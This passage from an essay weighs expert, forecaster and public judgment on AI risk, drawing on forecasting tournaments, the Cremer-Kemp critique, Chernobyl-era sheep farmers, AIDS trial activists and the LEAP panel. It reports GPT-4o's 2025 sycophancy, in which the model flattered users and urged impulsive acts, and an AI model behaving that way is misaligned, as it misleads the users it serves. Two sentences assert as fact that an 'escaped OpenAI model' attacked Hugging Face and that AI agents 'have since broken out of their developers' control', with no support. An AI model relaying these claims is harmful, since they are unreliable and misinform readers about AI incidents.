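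The case for copying this design is weaker for questions about AI risk than for questions like the height of the Eiffel Tower. People can estimate the tower's height from things they already know, such as the height of one floor, and nobody in Buenos Aires was relying on a shared expert who might have been wrong. Separate panels on AI that had all read the same misleading report could err in the same direction, and averaging their answers would not remove that error.

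Dividing people into small groups also keeps facts apart. If five people each hold one piece of a hidden profile and sit in five different groups, no group can put the pieces together. An organiser could fix this by collecting everyone's evidence first and sending it to all the groups, but that would give them a common source of error. I expect separate groups to work better for a numerical forecast that depends mainly on judgment. Diagnosing an incident seems to need one shared pool of evidence, because different people hold different logs.

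### Sceptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test of whether discussion reduces disagreement about AI risk. The institute recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023, after an earlier forecasting tournament had revealed large disagreements. Eleven were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and the other two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism community and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, so they were not a representative sample of AI experts.

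The participants read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

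Even this small shift had little to do with the discussion. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a failure to listen does not seem to explain their disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The two sides disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to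 kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Because both sides had heard the evidence but weighed it differently, this is closer to Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment than to a hidden profile.

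The two sides were much closer on a broader question than on whether AI would cause extinction or collapse by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the median concerned participant.

New evidence might resolve disagreements that discussion did not, but the participants did not expect this to happen quickly. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They made these forecasts in 2023, before incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by an escaped OpenAI model, and might answer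 differently now.

The lack of convergence suggests that discussion among well-informed people will not settle the largest disagreements about AI risk, even when they take the task seriously for two months. It does not show which side was right, or whether an average of the two sides' estimates would be more accurate than either.

Participants on both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because such a change would suggest that surprising new information had emerged. That is a sensible reason to pay attention to the first few people who change their minds. But if others follow them without seeing the information for themselves, their changes of mind add no further evidence.

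## What outsiders notice that a narrow expert group misses

Discussion can't bring out a fact that nobody in the group knows. A small group of experts may lack important facts, or fail to act on them, because its members learned the same methods and assumptions. It may also go wrong because its members all gain from the same answer.

Experts who share the same training can make the same errors, which limits the accuracy of their majority judgment. If every assessor measures a chatbot's risk with a fixed set of test questions, all of them will miss a harm that appears only after weeks of conversation, however careful they are.

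Shared interests push errors in a predictable direction, even when nobody lies. Suppose a safety test gives a worrying result in 90 per cent of runs on a dangerous model. A team that wants to release the model accepts a reassuring result at once but keeps rerunning the test after a worrying one, up to three times, in case something went wrong. Because it reports the danger only after four worrying results in a row, its chance of missing the danger rises from 10 to 34 per cent, and when it does miss the danger, everyone who reads its report will too.

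Shared assumptions and conflicts of interest need different remedies. Financially independent reviewers can still share the insiders' assumptions, as can a rival company's staff, who may have opposite interests but the same training. Outsiders also have interests, so replacing insiders with them may only bias judgments in a different direction.

### A critique from inside existential risk research

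In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that research on existential risk has both problems. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own field.

"Democratising Risk", a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argues that the most influential work on existential risk rests on three uncommon beliefs: that exploring ways of living beyond the human is valuable, that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and that in some situations we should choose whatever is best for the very distant future. These beliefs affect what the field counts as a catastrophe. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, failing to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion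 years without major technical progress would therefore be in the same category as extinction through nuclear war.

This part of the critique is about what counts as a correct judgment rather than how accurate judgments are. People can disagree about whether stagnation would be a catastrophe and still agree on how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be right, and they propose studying the likelihood of catastrophes separately from the ethics.

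Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the field's methods in ways that bear on accuracy. In the book-chapter version of *Democratising Risk*, they write that researchers typically took one hazard at a time and asked whether it could kill everyone, whereas disaster specialists also study how exposed and vulnerable people are and whether the response could make things worse. In their example, a moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it hit critical infrastructure, but a researcher who looks only for supervolcanoes would leave it out.

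Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop a powerful technology. Their counterexample is a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed further research. Researchers who assume a technology can't be stopped have no reason to estimate how much a ban would reduce the risk.

As for interests, a few wealthy donors provided much of the field's money. In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. Several people who made funding decisions replied that such criticism would not count against anyone, and some offered to fund more of it. Their replies are reassuring about their own decisions, but a researcher who wrongly expects to lose a grant may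 still keep quiet.

Cremer and Kemp's proposals include recruiting people who think differently and putting policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies. They claim that this would make predictions about extinction more accurate. Their main evidence is Hong and Page's work, which they describe as showing that diverse groups are more accurate even if each member is less accurate. But that work is about searching for solutions, not estimating the chance of an event that nobody has seen. Cremer and Kemp also point out that democracies prevent famines, which is more relevant, although a famine is far easier to notice than a small chance of extinction.

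Replies from within the field were mixed. One commenter on Cremer's post called the paper poorly argued, mainly because it covered too much, and complained that it did not address the existing case for steering technologies instead of banning them. The commenter also said it did not explain how a democratic process could include future generations.

Events since 2021 also suggest that the field's judgment was better than Cremer and Kemp thought. They objected that researchers ranked AI above better-documented dangers because it was easier to tell a complete story about AI. AI agents have since broken out of their developers' control, so a small and unrepresentative group apparently noticed something that most people had missed. The field also became more open to the idea of stopping, and many of its members supported the call for a moratorium on AI research in 2023.

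In August 2023, 18 researchers published a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which said that the field's methods and perspectives were still not diverse enough. Its main epistemic argument is that the evidence is too sparse to justify any single approach, so the field should pursue several. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute issued its own statement in favour of a pluralistic field. Critics commenting on the researchers' statement asked which differences it meant. One argued that such appeals really aim to bring in more left-wing environmentalists, and that nobody who writes "differences are a strength" wants more supporters of Donald Trump.

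This is a fair challenge to an argument from accuracy, which depends on what a newcomer can do that the others can't, not on which group the newcomer belongs to. The statement names neglected disciplines, including anthropology and political science, but someone would still have to show what each of them finds that the others don't.

### How varied the AI safety field is now

Cremer and Kemp wrote about all existential risks, at a time when there was much less research on AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 at the first two conferences of 2026.

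The growth has made the field less dependent on a few institutions. Of the nine papers in 2019, five had a link to one of the dedicated safety organisations or funders that the project tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the project could retrieve had such a link, although the method misses some. But Open Philanthropy still appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, while the next philanthropic funder appears in ten.

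The topics are less varied. Four technical ones (interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming) account for 73 per cent of the 2,328 safety papers, while 26 papers concern policy and governance and three concern biological risks. Machine learning conferences attract technical work, so the whole field is broader than this sample. But many technical safety researchers learn from this literature.

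People who study how AI might harm society also tend to work in separate groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers, distinguishing safety research, on topics such as deceptive models and loss of control, from ethics research, such as work on bias and accountability. They found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two.

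The divide is probably less sharp than this suggests, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers partly by keywords, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both communities. Separation also has an advantage, because two groups that rarely talk, like the separate groups in Buenos Aires, are less likely to copy each other's mistakes. But this only helps if someone combines their findings, which few people seem to be doing.

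Experts do not all worry about the same things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three risks that most concerned them from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8 per cent of answers. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5 per cent.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. Academics' average agreement with the statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly was 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 1.29 for safety researchers.

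Each group had knowledge gaps. About 63 per cent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers knew safety concepts better but knew slightly less about current machine learning. The respondents least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried. Field infers that explaining the concepts better would help, but the pattern could also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers.

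The survey is weak evidence about safety researchers. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the reported averages imply that seven safety researchers answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme, so they may share more assumptions than safety researchers generally do.

People who disagree sharply about AI can still share an assumption. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compared three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will destroy humanity; one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which asks whether such systems should be built at all. It found that all three described the risks of AI in deterministic terms. Three manifestos are weak evidence of what most researchers believe, but a panel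 drawn equally from these camps would look balanced and might never question that assumption.

### What the people affected can report

Elizabeth Anderson, building on John Dewey's account of democracy, explains how outsiders could correct an expert group without knowing more about its subject. Dewey compared the public to someone wearing a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if only the shoemaker knows how to mend it.

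In this account, a policy resembles an experiment. People report a problem, and discussion helps everyone imagine how each proposed solution would affect people in different circumstances. Officials try one of the proposals. Those affected report what happened through complaints, protests, the press and elections, and officials revise the policy. Participation therefore supplies facts before the decision and feedback after it, but only if the participants know something about the consequences.

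Anderson illustrates this with Bina Agarwal's research on village groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Men dominated the groups, but women gathered most of the firewood, so the groups lacked information that women had. The men made rules that left women without a practical way to get fuel, so women broke them. The men's patrols also missed many rule-breakers, while women who were in the forest every day could have noticed them more easily.

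Feedback works only if the people affected notice a consequence and connect it with its cause while decision-makers can still change course. These conditions are often met when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but not when an AI system quietly helps someone build a weapon, since the first people affected may learn about it in the attack. The public also can't see what AI agents do inside a laboratory. Anderson's argument is therefore much stronger for harms that build up gradually than for sudden catastrophes, though an early incident can sometimes warn of a later one.

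### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied what happened in Cumbria, a region of hill farms in north-west England, after the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986. Heavy rain in early May left radioactive caesium on the hills. The government first said there was nothing to worry about, but on 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected area. Its scientists expected levels to fall quickly, so the ban was to last three weeks. In July, with levels still high, ministers extended it indefinitely, and the last restrictions in Britain ended in 2012.

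The scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of plants. The Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soils, where grass can still take up caesium, so the sheep kept eating contaminated grass. Scientists, not the farmers, found this mistake after continued measurements showed that the forecast was wrong.

The farmers recognised that much of the official advice could not work. Officials suggested keeping lambs in the valleys, which were less contaminated, but the farmers knew that the valley grass would soon run out. One adviser suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said these animals would not eat.

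An experiment failed for a similar reason. Scientists spread a caesium-absorbing mineral on fenced plots at different concentrations and put sheep in each. The farmers warned that hill sheep, which are used to roaming, would lose condition in pens and spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason, without acknowledging the farmers' warning.

The farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby nuclear site at Sellafield, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the ratio of two forms of caesium pointed to Chernobyl. They later attributed only about half of the contamination to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including weapons tests and the fire. The farmers were right that there was another source, though they could not have measured its share.

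### The AIDS treatment activists

In the late 1980s, people with AIDS and their supporters in the United States objected to the way researchers tested new drugs. The sociologist Steven Epstein described how activists from groups such as ACT UP learned virology and statistics, challenged researchers at conferences and eventually joined the committees that planned federal trials.

To get clean comparisons, researchers often gave some patients a placebo, forbade other medicines and excluded people whose health could complicate the results. Activists pointed out that patients facing death did not behave as the designs assumed. Some had their pills analysed to find out whether they were getting the real drug, and others shared pills with fellow participants. Many lied about their health to get into a trial or secretly took other medicines.

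When participants in a drug trial secretly share their treatment, they can hide some of the drug's benefit. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate during a trial from 20 to 10 per cent. If two in five members of the placebo group secretly get the full treatment, their group's death rate falls to 16 per cent, and the trial shows a difference of six percentage points instead of ten. A statistician who did not know about the sharing would analyse the figures correctly and still underestimate the drug's benefit.

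The activists proposed admitting a wider range of patients to trials and letting them take other medicines, which would give participants fewer reasons to cheat and make the results more relevant to ordinary patients. Several leading statisticians came to agree. A 1990 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by David Byar and colleagues recommended broader entry criteria and more flexible designs. Community doctors had meanwhile tested inhaled pentamidine against a pneumonia that killed many AIDS patients, and regulators approved the drug in 1989 based on their results.

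The activists also made mistakes. They pressed regulators to approve drugs sooner, based on patients' immune cell counts rather than survival. In 1993 the large Concorde trial found that giving the drug AZT early raised the number of immune cells but did not lengthen lives. Some activists changed their minds, and in 1994 one group asked regulators to demand more evidence before approving another drug. Patients knew better than researchers how people behaved in trials, but this knowledge did not help them judge which laboratory measurement predicted survival.

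### How these cases came to be famous

Wynne and Epstein studied these disputes because they were interested in conflicts between official science and other kinds of knowledge. Later writers kept citing the cases because the outsiders were right about something important. The cases show that a narrow group can miss facts that outsiders know, but they don't show how often this happens, because they aren't a random sample of disputes between experts and the public.

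Outsiders can also misinterpret what they notice. After a British paper in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, many parents reported that their children had developed signs of autism soon after the injection. They were often right about the timing, but signs of autism usually become noticeable at about the age when children get this vaccine. A Danish study of more than 500,000 children later found that vaccinated children were no more likely to develop autism. Because parents misjudged the cause, fewer children got the vaccine.

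Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that calling the sheep farmers "lay people" is confusing, because the farmers were experts in hill farming who lacked certificates. The leading AIDS activists had spent years learning the science, and many were well educated. If this is right, both cases support finding people with relevant experience more than consulting the general public. A citizens' assembly of 150 people drawn at random from Britain in 1986 would almost certainly not have included a Cumbrian hill farmer.

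### Asking people to list AI harms

Researchers have begun to ask larger groups what AI might do to them. Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write short scenarios about generative AI in the news, then compared the effects each group expected. In a second study, 106 people in the United States wrote stories about personal chatbots and explained why the effects mattered to them. Unlike answering a general question about AI, writing a story requires people to imagine a harm in a particular life.

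In *Particip-AI* (2024), Jimin Mun and colleagues asked 295 people to propose uses for AI and imagine the harms and benefits of developing or not developing them. Participants thought more about personal life and society than about business, which gets most of developers' attention. Some of the harms they imagined, such as growing distrust of AI and of institutions, complemented those on experts' lists.

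The share of harms that count as new depends partly on how detailed the expert list is. Suppose someone writes that an elderly parent no longer answers calls from the hospital because the caller might be an AI impostor. A list with one category for fraud might seem to cover this, but a list that separates stolen money from missed medical care would show that the missed care had been left out. Ten new entries could therefore be ten separate harms that the experts overlooked, or they could all come from one category that the experts didn't divide finely enough.

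A harm can also be new to a list without being likely. Researchers could test people's foresight by keeping their lists and checking a few years later which harms had occurred and how many of those the experts had left out. They would also need to count the predicted harms that never occurred. Without this check, the studies show that wider groups produce additional ideas, as in the Hong-Page model, but not that they judge risks more accurately.

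Newer surveys suggest that the public misses things too. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) presented 960 Americans with scenarios in which generative AI could fail. It found that people can be good at using these systems while being unaware of harmful practices in how companies develop them. This fits Dewey's comparison, since wearing a shoe shows someone where it pinches but not how it was made.

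Public and expert concerns also overlap. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes a survey of 122 Germans in which cybersecurity was the most critical concern when both risk and likelihood were considered. This is close to the top choice of the 272 experts. The paper also reports a Pew Research Center comparison of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published AI research. The experts were much more optimistic about AI's effects on medical care, the economy and education. This may be because they understand the technology better, or because they benefit from it and rarely see it fail in other people's lives. The comparison does not show which explanation is correct.

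### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, of which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) is the fuller.

Users had helped to cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding them for good responses, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that several other changes may have contributed.

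OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the favourable results. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

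OpenAI completed the release by Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, people posted examples of the model giving absurd praise and dangerous encouragement, and by Sunday OpenAI accepted that it was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

So the public was wrong at first and right a few days later. Much the same kind of people took part each time, but they were answering a different question. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply, and millions of them measure very precisely what people like. They cannot show that a reply was bad for the person who liked it, and because most people enjoy agreement, adding more ratings does not cancel the error. People who complained in public shared whole conversations and explained what was wrong with them, so others could check the examples on their own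 accounts.

Specialists inside OpenAI noticed the problem before outsiders did, but the company gave their impression less weight than the ratings. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the figures look good. That reform gives more influence to insiders, not to the public. OpenAI also said it had not fully appreciated how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a fact about users that its tests did not cover.

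### Reporting flaws from outside

The public can find rare faults because there are so many users. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10,000. A company that tests 1,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. In ten million public conversations it will happen about 1,000 times, and if one in a hundred of the users who receive the answer reports it, the company will get about ten reports. But by then about 1,000 people will have received the answer. This way of finding faults is acceptable for rude replies but not for working instructions for a weapon.

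Users also find faults because they try things that developers did not think of. In 2020 people on Twitter noticed that the software that cropped photographs for previews seemed to keep white faces in the frame more often than Black ones. Twitter had tested the software for bias before release and found no problem. A second study by its researchers found a difference of four percentage points in favour of white people and eight in favour of women. The users were right about the direction of the racial difference, but the pairs of pictures they shared made it look larger than it was.

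A report of a flaw helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI lacks the arrangements that have long existed for software security, where many companies invite reports and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer whose systems might be affected. The centre matters because a weakness in one model often exists in others.

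Opening such a channel also brings false alarms, which have become easy to produce. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying for reports of security flaws because too many were worthless, many of them written by AI. Asking for a conversation or a test that others can repeat would let reviewers reject bad reports quickly without judging who sent them. But it would also exclude someone like the nurse who sees patients act on bad advice and never sees their conversations with the AI.

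## Specialist knowledge and the forecasting record

A developer can quickly test a reported flaw without knowing who reported it. Nobody can test as quickly whether a whole system is safe, or whether AI will outperform human researchers within two years, so it matters more who judges those questions. The expertise objection holds that only specialists can judge them well.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 50 times to plan a difficult step in making a biological weapon, and the model fails every time. These failures may be almost no evidence about what the model can do, depending on whether it had the software tools it needed, whether it withheld answers it could have given, and whether a thief could strip out its safety training. A specialist would ask about all three, but most readers would find the result reassuring. Readers who do not know what to ask will tend to err in the same direction.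 If each of them is more likely to be wrong than right, Condorcet's theorem counts against wider participation.

### Errors that do not cancel

The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument about economic policy in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). Some defenders of democracy had assumed that uninformed voters' mistakes were random and cancelled out. Suppose one voter in a hundred knows the right answer and the rest toss a coin. In an electorate of a million, the coin tosses split almost evenly, so the informed voters' choice almost certainly wins. But if each uninformed voter has only a 49 per cent chance of being right, the right answer gets about 49.5 per cent of the vote and almost certainly loses.

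Caplan used a 1996 survey of about 1,500 Americans and 250 economists to argue that the public's mistakes tend to go in the same direction. The public was more inclined than the economists to blame foreign competition and high profits for economic trouble, and much of the difference remained after Caplan allowed for income, job security and political views. Caplan argued that this happens because a single vote almost never changes an election, so voters lose nothing by believing what they like. The same is true of someone answering a poll about AI, but less so of a member of a small panel, whose vote might decide the outcome.

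The philosopher Jason Brennan drew a more radical conclusion in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argued that if most voters are systematically mistaken, the jury theorem is a reason not to give everyone an equal vote, and countries should consider experimenting with epistocracy.

Caplan treated the economists' opinions as the standard of correctness, but anyone who distrusts experts can reject that standard. Forecasts avoid this problem because they can eventually be checked against what happened.

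### Earlier research on experts and lay people

In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by how risky they were. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students put nuclear power first, but a group of experts put it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused per year. Lay people could estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but they also rated a hazard as riskier if it was unfamiliar, frightening or capable of causing a disaster. Slovic argued in 1987 that these were legitimate concerns that experts' assessments tended to leave out. On this view, the two groups disagreed partly about what "risk" means.

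In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies of expert and public risk judgments and found little evidence that experts were more accurate than the public, or even that they judged differently. Slovic's expert group had only 15 members, including a lawyer and a geographer, and few of them can have specialised in more than a handful of the 30 hazards. In later studies, the experts also differed from the public in sex, age and education, which affect how people rate risks. Rowe and Wright showed that nobody had properly tested whether experts are more accurate, but they did not show that lay people are as accurate as experts.

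In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared two decades of political and economic forecasts by about 280 specialists with actual events. He reported that the specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. Students with only a short briefing did worse than both groups, and simple extrapolation did better than both.

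### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock later helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose subjects included AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the institute designed the tournament to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

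The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.1 and 12 per cent. Experts were more pessimistic about other dangers too. Specialists in nuclear war put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at 0.55 per cent, compared with 0.074 per cent for superforecasters.

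*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. The institute's smaller 2023 project with sceptics and worried experts had the same result. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when the embarrassment of a bad score is too far off to worry about. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Several participants have offered explanations less flattering to the tournament, such as fatigue after months of work, team loyalty, and the difficulty of changing anyone's mind in an online comment thread.

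The tournament's experts were not typical of their professions. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who choose to spend months forecasting extinction, and who stay to the end, may have been more worried about it to begin with.

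The institute also surveyed the public, and found that people who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. Surveying more people in either format would not show which estimate to believe. Researchers have not tested whether the format affects experts as strongly.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

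By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Four of those 38 questions were about AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
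|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the experts were closer. If the four questions were independent, the actual results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. However, all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the results are closer to one success for the experts than to four.

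Specialist knowledge may not explain that success either. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. If experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, they would do well on AI and badly on hydrogen even with no more knowledge than the superforecasters.

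Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Generalists with good forecasting habits did about as well as specialists, which counts against the simplest form of the expertise objection. But a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd, so the results do not help the case for consulting the public. This comparison exaggerates the effect of ability and knowledge, though, because tournament participants had months to work on their answers and the public only filled in a survey.

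Individual participants in the tournament also failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules benefited from questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

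### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute began a larger study, known as LEAP, in June 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys that track the beliefs of a panel that started with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute weights the public's answers to match the population, but it mostly recruited members of the public who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, so they may forecast better than typical citizens.

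In the first three surveys, forecasts barely differed between experts from different fields. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between fields showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not systematically more sceptical than people who worked in the AI industry. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of forecasts and more in 21 per cent.

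Two later surveys from the institute asked about timelines and major risks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first, conducted in April and May, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the second, conducted in May and June. In the table, a task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, and a major harm event is one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The first three rows give median forecasts.

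| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software tasks that AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the length will reach 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

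In Slovic's studies, some lay groups rated a new technology as much riskier than experts did. In this survey, the public was more pessimistic than the experts about AI's overall effects but thought a major harm event much less likely. Both answers make sense for people who expect AI to be less powerful than experts do. They could expect it to harm schoolwork and friendships without ever being able to shut down a power grid. Different ideas of what counts as "risk" cannot easily explain the gap in how likely the two groups thought the event was, because the survey defined it precisely.

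The surveys also asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, those figures rise to 1 and 10 per cent. The institute calls this roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold. The 10 per cent estimate is close to the 12 per cent that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, although LEAP's experts come from a much wider range of fields.

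Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are easy to misread. The survey defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Together, these figures imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

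### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute made a similar mistake in its own first report on LEAP. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would later choose each one as closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the report presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

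Readers pointed out two errors in the report. It had left out the qualification that a scenario can be the closest of three to what happens without itself happening. More seriously, it had treated a predicted share of votes as a probability. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress, in which case 80 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise 4 per cent would. This expert expects a vote share of 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 4, or 23 per cent. A second expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 per cent of the panel to judge it rapid anyway. Both give the same answer, though only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

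In November 2025 the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction still matters for anyone using the 2026 figures, because combining the catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, and the 23 per cent is not the probability of the rapid one.

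### The panel's forecasts and the events of 2026

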